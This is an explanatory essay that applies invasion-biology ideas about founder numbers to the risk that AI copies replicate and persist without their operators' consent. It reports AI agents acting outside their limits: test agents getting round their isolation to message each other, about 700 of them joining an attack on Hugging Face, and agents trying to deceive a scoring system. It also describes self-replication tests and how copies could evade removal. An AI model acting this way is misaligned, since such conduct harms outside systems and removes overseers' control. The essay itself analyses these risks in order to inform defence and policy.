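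Species with several known introductions had lost a median of 7.9% of their alleles, compared with 14.3% for species with only one, but the two groups overlapped widely and their losses of heterozygosity did not differ significantly. In 27 deliberately introduced species, allele loss peaked about 84 years after introduction and was smaller in older populations. Dlugosch and Parker suggest that this is because separate introductions take decades to mix. However, the pattern comes from comparing different species, and studies of populations of intermediate age more often used genetic markers that reveal larger losses.

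These markers can be poor guides to a population's ability to adapt. Traits such as height depend on many genes, so losing rare versions of those genes may hardly reduce variation in the trait. In silky bentgrass, an invasive grass, 25 of 31 traits varied about as much in introduced populations as in native ones, three varied more and three varied less. Canary Island St John's wort lost genetic diversity when people planted it in Hawaii and California, yet it adapted its growth rate and flowering time. It spread from small plantings to cover tens of hectares at each of three sites within 50 years.

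An experiment with brown anoles shows even more directly that a population started by a few founders can adapt. Kolbe and colleagues (2012) released one male and one female on each of seven small islands. The lizards evolved shorter hind legs on every island, as the researchers had predicted from the narrower vegetation there. Differences between the populations due to the chance choice of founders also persisted.

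Dlugosch and Parker conclude that preventing introduced populations from exchanging genes may reduce their ability to adapt but probably won't stop them expanding. Their review covers only species that established, so it leaves out any introductions that failed because of low genetic diversity. If there were many such failures, the genetic harm from a small founding group would look smaller than it was.

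Among established populations of the sea squirt *Styela clava*, one with low genetic diversity reached pest numbers at Prince Edward Island in Canada, while a highly diverse one at Lyttelton in New Zealand did not become abundant (*Global Phylogeography of the Widely Introduced North West Pacific Ascidian Styela clava*). The two sites differ in many other ways, so genetic diversity might still help a population grow at either one.

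### Following species through several stages

Amani Botanical Garden in Tanzania, founded in 1902, kept detailed records of the alien plants it received. In *Factors explaining alien plant invasion success in a tropical ecosystem*, Dawson, Burslem and Hulme (2009) combined these records with surveys of how the plants had fared about a century later.

| Outcome | Species that did better |
|---|---|
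| Producing new plants | Tropical species and those with larger seeds |
| Naturalization | Species planted earlier, with faster growth, fewer seeds per fruit, smaller seeds and tolerance of shade |
| Distance spread from the original plantings | Species with more seeds per fruit |
| Spread across the garden | Tropical species and those dispersed by animals that feed in the canopy |
| Establishment in closed forest | Species with larger seeds and those dispersed by animals that feed in the canopy |

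Having many seeds per fruit hindered naturalization but helped species spread away from the plantings. A study that combined both outcomes into one measure of success could have found no effect of this trait. The results for naturalization were less secure than those for spread, because most of the effects on naturalization weakened once the researchers allowed for how closely related the species were.

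Dawson and colleagues also tested propagule pressure, but their summary does not list it among the main predictors at any stage. This is evidence against a dominant effect in the garden, though the plantings may have been too alike to reveal a smaller one. Kiswaga, Mbwambo and colleagues (2020) report in *More widespread alien tree species do not have larger impacts on regeneration* that gardeners there planted the study's alien trees and bamboos at similar densities. Early plantings in Hawaii had a similar limitation. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* reports that foresters there typically planted six to 30 individuals of each species, so these plantings could not show what happens after a release of thousands.

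Other research does link introductions with later stages of invasion. *Parasites as Drivers and Passengers of Human-Mediated Biological Invasions*, a review, reports that species released in larger numbers also tend to spread further. *A global assessment of a large monocot family* found that plants of the arum family were more likely both to naturalize and to become invasive if people had introduced them to more regions. But plants introduced to more regions also have more chances to succeed somewhere, as with the mammals released at many locations.

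The influence of introductions can also depend on the scale of the study. Padmanaba, Tomlinson and colleagues (2017), in *Alien plant invasions of protected areas in Java, Indonesia*, surveyed 403 plots in eight national parks and found 67 invasive plant species. The history of introductions seemed as important as the environment to which species grew in which park. Within parks, tree cover and altitude usually mattered most. This makes sense if people carry plants to a park, and shade and temperature then determine where in the park they can grow.

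The effect of founder number is especially hard to judge when people keep planting a species after it establishes. Later releases may have caused the same problem for New Zealand's birds. Suppose foresters plant 50 trees in 1950, see them thrive, and plant another 100,000 across the region over the next 40 years. By 2000 the species grows wild around most of the plantations. The total number planted would predict its range well, although the first 50 trees might have founded only one local population. To separate the effects of the first and later plantings, researchers need the date, place and size of each one. They could then test whether the size of the first planting predicts spread in species that were planted only once, and whether later plantings speed up spread near the new sites.

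### The Asian hornet and other tiny foundings

The Asian hornet, *Vespa velutina*, reached France by accident around 2004 and has spread through much of western Europe. Arca, Mougel and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstructing the invasion and the demographic history of the yellow-legged hornet*, compared DNA from native hornets with DNA from hornets in France and Korea. Both introduced populations had lost genetic diversity, and they probably came from separate introductions. The researchers conclude that very few females, or possibly just one that had mated with several males, started the invasion.

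Such a female needs no mate on arrival. *Managing incursions of Vespa velutina nigrithorax in the UK* reports that a French colony can produce up to 350 new queens in a season. If 1% of them founded successful colonies, the number of colonies would multiply by 3.5 each year, and a population that started with one colony would be less than four years behind one that started with 100.

Hornets spread at 75 to 82 km a year in France but 12.4 km a year in Korea. Since both populations went through a genetic bottleneck, a large difference in founder number probably doesn't explain the gap. Climate, competitors or accidental transport by people might explain it better, though two invasions are too few to tell.

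The small number of founders may still have slowed the hornet's spread. Sex is determined in hornets the same way as in the inbred bees described earlier, so inbreeding causes some eggs that would otherwise become female workers to develop into males. Darrouzet, Gévar and colleagues (2015) found in *Production of Early Diploid Males by European Colonies of the Invasive Hornet* that young French colonies frequently produced such males. These males do no work for the colony, so the researchers expect them to hamper its growth and, in turn, the species' expansion. The hornet spread rapidly, but nobody knows whether a more genetically diverse population would have spread faster.

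*Contrasting patterns from two invasion fronts suggest a niche shift* describes a second founding event in north-western Iberia. Hornets from France spread along Spain's northern coast until they met this second population, and genetic diversity then rose substantially. The French hornets had therefore already crossed northern Spain without the added diversity.

The cactus moth also spread throughout the Caribbean after what was probably a single introduction in 1957, according to *Local dispersal pathways during the invasion of the cactus moth*. This case shows that a species can spread widely despite a low propagule number, but it doesn't show the same for a low propagule size, because the one introduction could have included many moths.

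If the invasion did begin with one mated hornet, then a single mated female can be enough to establish the species, as a single female was for the loosestrife beetle. But the number of arrivals could still have affected the chance of an invasion. Suppose 200 queens reach Europe in separate shipments over several years, and each has a 0.5% chance of founding a population. There is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and in more than half of those cases, only one does. Geneticists would then correctly trace the invasion to a single female, but they would find no sign of the other 199 queens, which left no descendants. If only 100 queens had arrived, the chance of an invasion would have been 39%.

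Genetic studies of established invaders therefore cannot measure the propagule pressure that preceded establishment. They also cover only introductions that succeeded. Single hornets that arrived elsewhere and died would not appear in them, so a list of invasions from one founder cannot show how often one founder is enough.

### Damage per individual and total damage

Kiswaga and colleagues use a definition of impact that Parker, Simberloff and Lonsdale proposed:

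total impact = range × average abundance × effect per individual

If an introduced tree species covers 1,000 hectares at 50 trees per hectare, and each tree prevents two native seedlings from growing, the forest loses 100,000 seedlings. A species that covers only 100 hectares at the same density does equal damage if each tree prevents 20 seedlings from growing. Founder number could plausibly affect range and abundance, but there is little reason to expect it to change the effect of each individual, such as how many honeybees a hornet eats.

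In Amani Botanical Garden, Kiswaga and colleagues tested whether widespread alien species do more damage per tree. They sowed seeds of three native trees beneath 29 alien species, and counted wild seedlings beneath most of the same species. Neither measure was related to how far the alien species had spread. They usually sampled only one tree of each species, so they could have missed a weak relationship. Still, an earlier literature review by Ricciardi and Cohen also found no relationship between spread and impact across several groups of organisms.

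These studies compare spread with impact, but few experiments directly test whether founder number affects impact. *Propagule Pressure, Habitat Conditions and Clonal Integration Influence the Establishment and Growth* found that introducing more pieces of alligator weed, an invasive plant that grows from fragments, greatly increased its growth, especially among other plants. This suggests that more founders increase the weed's impact at first, but not necessarily after it has filled the available space. By contrast, *Solutions in microbiome engineering* reports that when several microbial species invade together, propagule pressure has little effect on their establishment or on how the resident community functions.

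Even if founder number affects only establishment, it changes the expected damage from an introduction. In the earlier example, releases of ten and 100 animals establish 26% and 95% of the time. If every established population eventually causes $1 million of damage a year, whatever its starting size, the expected damage rises from about $260,000 a year for the smaller release to $950,000 for the larger. A biologist who compared only the established populations would find no effect of founder number on impact, even though the larger release was far more likely to cause damage.

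## Whether identical AI copies count as separate founders

Some researchers worry that an AI model could copy itself from computer to computer and keep running without permission. The number of copies might then affect the outcome much as the number of founders affects an animal introduction. But AI copies can be far more alike than most animals. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training, and a computer can duplicate these exactly.

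### What establishment would mean for AI

An AI population would be established if its copies kept themselves running and replaced those that were lost, without the consent of the model's developer or operator. Copies that a company or hobbyist chooses to run would not count, however many there were. They would be like the budgerigars of Tresco, which bred while people fed and sheltered them.

According to the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, the AI company Anthropic defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. Establishment is a stricter test because the population also has to last.

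Black, Stickland and colleagues divide autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, taking a model's weights from the computers that hold them, starting copies on other computers, and persisting there for long periods. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of "recursive replication", a new copy's ability to make further copies. A copy that lacks this ability is like a sterile animal, and its line ends when someone shuts it down.

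Anthropic expects that a population of AI copies on household devices might take days to double. Suppose each copy makes another every five days on average, and defenders remove each copy after an average of four days. Copies are then lost faster than they are made, and the population dies out however many it starts with. If removal takes ten days instead, copies are lost half as fast as they are made, and the formula for independent founders gives a single copy a 50% chance of establishing. These scenarios remain hypothetical, as Anthropic had not yet seen a fully rogue replicator in October 2026, according to Dutchcowboys' *AI-modellen kunnen zichzelf binnenkort kopiëren zonder dat we het kunnen stoppen*.

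### What to count as one founder

Biologists can usually count animals without much argument about what one animal is. For AI there are at least four candidates.

| Possible unit | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|
| A set of parameters | A stored file does nothing until something runs it, and one file can supply thousands of running copies |
| A running copy | Some copies may lack the tools or access to make others |
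| An account with a computing provider | One account can run many copies, and closing it stops them all |
| A machine | One machine can run several copies, and one copy can occupy several machines |

Anthropic split a single model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, according to *The AI That Refuses to Die* in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. Counting each box as a founder would give 15, but together they run only one copy, and unplugging a few might stop it.

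Counting sets of parameters can also undercount founders. *Personality self-replicators*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) that would copy only a handful of files defining their identity, while a commercial provider kept running the model. A thousand such agents could spread without creating a new set of parameters.

The closest equivalent of a propagule is a running AI copy or agent that has everything it needs to make another. One that lacks those means cannot found a population, just as an Argentine ant worker cannot without a queen. Researchers would also need to record how many founders depend on the same account, provider or model, because the number of founders does not show this.

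### When one flaw defeats every copy

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw that defeats all its copies. If it has no such flaw, each copy independently has a 1% chance of establishing a population. The chance that at least one of *N* copies succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ).

A single copy succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. If the copies had this same individual chance but were fully independent, the chance of at least one success would be

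1 − 0.995ᴺ.

| Copies | Possible shared flaw | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 50% | over 99.9% |

The possible shared flaw hardly matters for ten copies, because they would probably all fail anyway. For a thousand copies, it halves the chance of establishment, to about the same as for 138 independent copies. An average of five of the thousand succeed with or without the possible flaw, but when the flaw is possible, either none succeed or about ten do.

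Using different models would help more than adding copies of the same one. Splitting 1,000 copies equally between two models with unrelated flaws would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%, and splitting them equally among five such models would raise it to 94%.

Earlier failures are also stronger evidence about the next copy's chances when copies can share a flaw. After 100 copies of one model have failed, the probability that the model is flawed rises from 50% to 73%, so the next copy's chance of success falls from 0.5% to about 0.27%. Changing the model could remove the flaw, which would make the earlier failures a poor guide to later attempts. If the shared obstacle were temporary, such as a week of intensive monitoring, copies started after it ended would have a separate chance.

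### The marbled crayfish

Some animals are also nearly identical copies of one another. The marbled crayfish, *Procambarus virginalis*, reproduces without mating and has genetically uniform offspring. It first appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995. *The marbled crayfish as a paradigm for saltational speciation* finds that all marbled crayfish have a single origin, and reports that releases since about 2003 have founded wild populations in central Europe and Madagascar. *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin* confirms, using genome sequences of animals from many places, that the world population is largely a single clone.

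These near-identical founders have had different outcomes. *Procambarus virginalis Lyko, 2017* lists established populations in 17 countries, and wild populations that had not yet established in Denmark, Estonia, Canada and China. Although the crayfish share a genome, each release is a separate attempt with respect to chance events and local conditions. A cold winter in Estonia, for example, does not harm crayfish in Madagascar.

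The clone's success in Madagascar is more surprising. People introduced it there around 2005, and it now occupies more than 100,000 square kilometres of varied habitat. *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* notes that, under the Red Queen hypothesis, a lack of genetic variation should severely limit a species' ability to adapt and multiply. *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* suggests that the crayfish adapt through chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering their sequence. The evidence for this is indirect, mainly the lack of genetic differences for natural selection to act on. *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* found systematic genetic differences between populations that live far apart, so the clone is also starting to diversify.

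The marbled crayfish shows that identical founders can start many separate populations. Like the Asian hornet, it does not show how often such founders succeed, because failures may have gone unrecorded. The crayfish may also understate the risk that AI copies all fail together. A disease that could kill every marbled crayfish would still have to travel from Germany to Madagascar, whereas a provider could block a model in both places on the same day.

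### Which Allee effects would remain

AI copies that can each reproduce alone avoid mate shortages, single-sex groups and inbreeding. Small groups could still do worse if copies had to pool resources. Suppose a rented server costs $1,000 a month and can run up to eight copies, each of which earns $200 a month. Three copies lose $400 a month, five break even, and eight make a profit of $600, so a group needs at least five copies to avoid running out of money. Copies that hijacked a server instead of renting one would avoid this threshold.

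Computing power can create a similar threshold. If a model needs the combined memory of 15 TV boxes, hijacking 14 is not enough to run even one copy. If defenders can remove only a fixed number of copies a day, being in a large group could also protect copies from removal, much as it protects animals from predators.

Cooperation may be another advantage, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence for it. Agents that the company was testing and had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

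Large groups can also attract attention. Earlier that month, heavy agent activity had overloaded a shared software repository and caused an outage, which led OpenAI to start a security investigation. A few quiet agents might have gone unnoticed for longer. More copies could therefore lower each copy's chance of survival, the opposite of an Allee effect.

### How independent copies might be

Identical copies can face very different circumstances. One may run on a closely monitored company server and another on a neglected home device. Their instructions and tools may differ, or one may start after defenders have fixed a weakness that another exploited. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data, changes a copy's parameters, so it is no longer identical to the others.

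Copies could also diverge by learning. Banyan Hill reports that in another Anthropic experiment, successive instances of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, and each inherited notes on what earlier ones had tried. Two lines of instances that started with the same parameters could accumulate different notes and stop making the same mistakes. If they exchanged notes, however, one line's discoveries would help both, and its errors would harm both.

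Different instructions may produce less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that computer code written by one model varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the instructions, or the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, did not solve the problem.

Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers.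 More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

The researchers also simulated a job market, which roughly shows how this affects repeated attempts. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When every firm used the same language model, they were only about twice as likely. An applicant whom the model ranked low gained little from applying to more firms, just as extra copies add little if they all face the same obstacle.

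*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data made little difference. The comparison with people is loose because the human figures come from other research. Hard questions can also make errors look alike. If two forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would match perfectly without any shared flaw.

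Neither study measured whether models fail to survive for the same reasons. If the flaws of the two models in the earlier calculation had a correlation of 0.77, dividing 1,000 copies between them would raise the chance of establishment from 50% to only 56%, instead of the 75% expected if the flaws were independent. Nobody has shown that the correlation is this strong for flaws that would stop a model from spreading. Copies of a single model are presumably more alike than the models in these studies.

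Copies can also fail together because they rely on the same company. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that the first agents of this kind will need advanced commercial models, which would let a few providers stop them. This would become harder once the agents used many different models, or models they could run themselves. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports that agents on hijacked household devices would have no central switch-off point. But if they all entered through the same weakness, a single software update could still keep all of them out of new devices.

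Size is another shared weakness. Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would almost certainly expose a large model. A rule that flagged such transfers could catch every copy, whatever its instructions. It would be less useful against small models or agents that copied only a few files.

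### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The OpenAI incident shows how closely the behaviour of many agents can become linked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of the same model.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent shared a way into Hugging Face's systems. This timing is better evidence that the agents' decisions were linked than the high share alone, which 533 isolated agents could also have produced if each was inclined to attack.

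The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the test's scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, so they put great effort into deceiving it. METR understands that no such check existed and that agents could have passed by submitting answers they already had. A large fraction of the agents then went silent at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because the same outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

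None of this counts as establishment, because OpenAI had started the agents and was supplying their computing power. New agents kept joining the board, but they came from further batches the company launched, so they were more like later releases of animals than births. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer working on the same task, but it had not created the newcomer.

Researchers also cannot tell from the incident how much of the shared behaviour came from identical parameters, because the agents had similar tasks and read each other's messages. They could find out by testing many models in a secure network, running 1,000 copies of each and preventing the copies from communicating. With the chances of success used in the earlier calculation, fully independent copies would produce about five successes for almost every model, while copies with shared flaws would produce none for half of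 the models and about ten for each of the others.

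## Open-weight AI models and the number of chances to establish

The number of AI copies that could start an uncontrolled population depends partly on who holds the model's parameters. If a company keeps them on its own computers, as Anthropic does with Claude 4, outsiders can only send the model requests. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on suitable hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places both kinds of access on a range from models no outsider can use to models whose developers publish the training data and code along with the parameters.

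The idea of propagule pressure suggests an argument against publishing parameters:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them.
2. The more people hold the parameters, the more often someone will start a self-copying agent, on purpose or by accident.
3. Each attempt has some chance of founding a population that persists.
4. Publishing parameters therefore raises the chance that at least one population persists.

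When someone deliberately releases an AI agent, the first copy runs with that person's consent, so the population would count as established only once it no longer needed that person's help.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports the claim that developers lose control of models they publish. Users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusal of harmful requests and switch off any monitoring software. The developer can't patch weaknesses found later, because it no longer hosts the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, adds that defenders would have to disable every copy of a self-spreading agent to contain it. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR treat self-replication as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI.

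Deleting the original files would not remove the versions other people have made from them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of a single IBM model. Alibaba's Qwen family has 151,448, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, and gained roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads were of derivatives made from other derivatives.

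Supporters of open models mostly defend them on other grounds. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites lower costs and greater control over how people design and use AI. The UK AI Security Institute also accepts that openness allows more independent scrutiny. These benefits may justify some risk, but they don't show that the risk is small. To show that, critics of the argument have to dispute the number of attempts or each attempt's chance of success.

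### From downloads to attempts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. By March 2026, people and automated systems had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. But a download is only a request for a model's files. According to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, the public counts include automated systems and repeat requests from the same user. The number of downloads can be far above the number of running copies if a testing program requests the same model every night, or far below it if a company downloads the model once and runs thousands of copies.

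A running copy of a model becomes a founder only if it escapes its operator's control, just as a garden plant does only if it escapes the garden. Suppose a model has a million downloads and 50,000 running copies. If a tenth of those copies have tools that let them act on other computers, and one in 1,000 of those with tools escapes, the model produces five founders. Suppose another model has only 100,000 downloads, but companies run 50,000 copies of it, all as agents with such tools. At the same escape rate, it produces 50 founders.

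Download counts do not always match use. Meta's Llama models had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen. But by August 2025 their recorded share of the text that open models processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had fallen to zero. The data list only the ten most used open models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama. A model from Xiaomi reached 27% of the same traffic within about a month of its release, without a matching rise in downloads. Lambert and Brand find that downloads and use correlate strongly overall, so downloads are a reasonable guide to popularity, though a much weaker guide to the number of agents that could escape.

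About 75% of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In May 2026 the ten most downloaded models with one to five billion parameters together had about 840 million downloads, compared with about 120 million for the ten most downloaded models with over 250 billion. At one byte per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, while DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, needs about 671 gigabytes. Small models can run in far more places but are generally less capable, so a total download count mixes many weak candidates for establishment with a few stronger ones.

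Counting models is no better than counting downloads. Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, but about half have fewer than 200 downloads each, and the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average, so the number of people who have ever downloaded it may keep rising long after most have stopped using it.

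Publishing one more model may not add any attempts. If 100 people intend to release a self-copying agent, and each will use the best open model available, a new model changes which one they use and perhaps their chance of success, but there are still 100 attempts. Accidental escapes are more likely to rise with the number of running agents. The argument that more models mean more chances to establish is therefore stronger for accidents than for deliberate releases, unless easier access also leads more people to try.

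### What replication tests have measured

RepliBench, Black and colleagues' set of tests, measures separate abilities that an AI model would need to replicate. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at starting copies on other computers and keeping access to them.

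A model can average 60% across the stages of replication and still have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. For example, if a model succeeds at four independent stages 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time, its chance of completing all four is only about 6%. The UK AI Security Institute also cautions that its tests are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to complete the stages in sequence, undetected. It judged the models of the time unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

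*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. *SOCK* (2025) also requires replication to persist across different computing environments, which is closer to establishment. It found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty keeping track of context and making decisions when several agents work together.

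Some models have since completed the whole process in tests. In earlier experiments, Pan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave the AI agent access to the target computer. In the 2026 Palisade experiments, agents broke into the target themselves and transferred a full set of parameters. A replica then broke into another computer and produced another working replica. The longest chain covered three such steps. This is the first result here that resembles reproduction over several generations, but it does not show that a population would survive defenders trying to remove it.

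A closed model normally has no access to its own parameters, so it cannot copy itself unless someone steals them or leaves them exposed. It can still spread an open model, however. In the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, broke into the target and installed a copy of an open-weight Qwen model in 81% of attempts. Keeping the most capable models closed would therefore not prevent this kind of replication while suitable open models remain available.

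Whether a population of AI copies grows depends on how many attempts each copy has to make another, as well as how often those attempts succeed. Suppose every copy, including each new one, succeeds in 81% of its attempts. If defenders remove each copy after one attempt, it makes 0.81 new copies on average, and the population dies out. If each copy has time for two attempts, it makes 1.62 on average, and a single founder has about a 94% chance of establishing a population. A small delay in removal can therefore matter more than a large increase in the number of founders.

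At the time of its report, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That is more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate releases, because someone who holds the parameters can instruct or retrain the model to replicate.

### When a large number of attempts is not enough

Many attempts can be harmless if each is unlikely enough to succeed. The table shows the chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds.

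| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Critics can therefore accept that people have downloaded open models billions of times and still think the risk is negligible. The replication tests don't show which row applies, because they don't measure how likely an attempt would be to succeed against real defences.

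Not knowing which row applies also limits how much we can infer from the number of attempts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a 90% chance that no attempt can succeed. With 100,000 attempts, the overall risk is 6.3%. Ten times as many attempts raise it only to 10%, because there is a 90% chance that replication is impossible. Copies of one model may also share flaws, which similarly limits how much additional attempts raise the risk.

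The chance that an attempt succeeds can change after a model is published, because people may build better software around it even though its parameters stay the same. In late 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the best such software raised average success on a coding test by almost 40% over models with only basic software. Defences can also improve, so whether an old open model becomes more or less dangerous depends on whether the software or the defences improve faster. The developer cannot withdraw the model if it becomes more dangerous.

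### The lag between closed and open models

If closed models gain dangerous abilities first, defenders have some time to prepare before open models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute notes that some people call this time an "adaptation buffer". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

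General capability may be the wrong measure for replication, which also requires skill at breaking into computers or at working unaided for long periods. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the overall lag by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that tests may overstate the lag, because researchers often test open models through outside services that may run them badly.

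These differences could determine whether defenders finish repairs in time. Suppose a closed model becomes able to spread between computers in January, and defenders need five months to fix the weaknesses it exploits. An equally capable open model would arrive a month before the repairs are finished if the lag is four months, or a month after if it is six. The lag helps only if someone tests the closed model, recognises the ability and tells the people who maintain vulnerable systems.

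Openness can help defenders. Researchers outside the large companies can examine an open model directly, and a hospital could use one to look for weaknesses in its own network without sending sensitive data to an outside provider. But defenders have to find and repair many machines, because an attacker needs only one that has been neglected. Open models would reduce the chance that each attempt succeeds only if defenders applied what they learned widely enough.

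Closed models also run in large numbers. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping parameters private does not prevent agents from acting outside their instructions. It does give the company a way to stop them, if it notices and the agents still depend on its computers. Comparing only the number of copies would miss this difference.

### Fewer attempts or a lower chance per attempt

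Governments and companies could reduce the number of attempts by delaying or restricting the publication of capable models, or by limiting which agents can act on other computers. They could lower the chance that each attempt succeeds by securing devices, checking the identity of people who rent computing power, and removing rogue copies faster.

The next table compares some of these measures. It uses the earlier scenario in which each copy makes another every five days on average, and assumes that attempts are independent. The last two columns differ in how often an attempt gets a first copy running outside its operator's control.

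| Attempts | Average time before removal | Every attempt gets a copy running | One attempt in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 99.9% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 10 days | 97% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 6 days | 84% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 5 days | 0% | 0% |

As with introduced animals, halving the number of attempts makes little difference when success is almost certain, but faster removal can eliminate the risk. However, the calculation assumes that defenders remove copies equally quickly everywhere. If copies last for months on neglected home devices, a population could persist there even when companies remove theirs within hours, much as measles can persist in a poorly vaccinated community.

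Restrictions on publication have to come before release, and they bind only the developers they cover. American models account for just over a third of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, and Chinese models for more than half. A rule in the United States alone would not affect most of the existing supply and might lead users to switch to foreign models. It would still help if American developers were about to publish the first open model able to replicate reliably, since a delay would give defenders more time.

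A more selective option is to publish a model without the knowledge that makes it dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. Such a model could have millions of holders, and each attempt could still have a low chance of success. The institute says it is unclear how precise or effective the technique is in practice. It may be especially hard to apply to replication, which relies on ordinary skills such as renting servers and installing software.

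Better defences work against open models, closed models and derivatives, including those that people have already downloaded, but they have to keep working as models improve. Defenders also have to protect every kind of computer on which a copy could run, whereas a publication rule only has to restrict the few models near the threshold of reliable replication.
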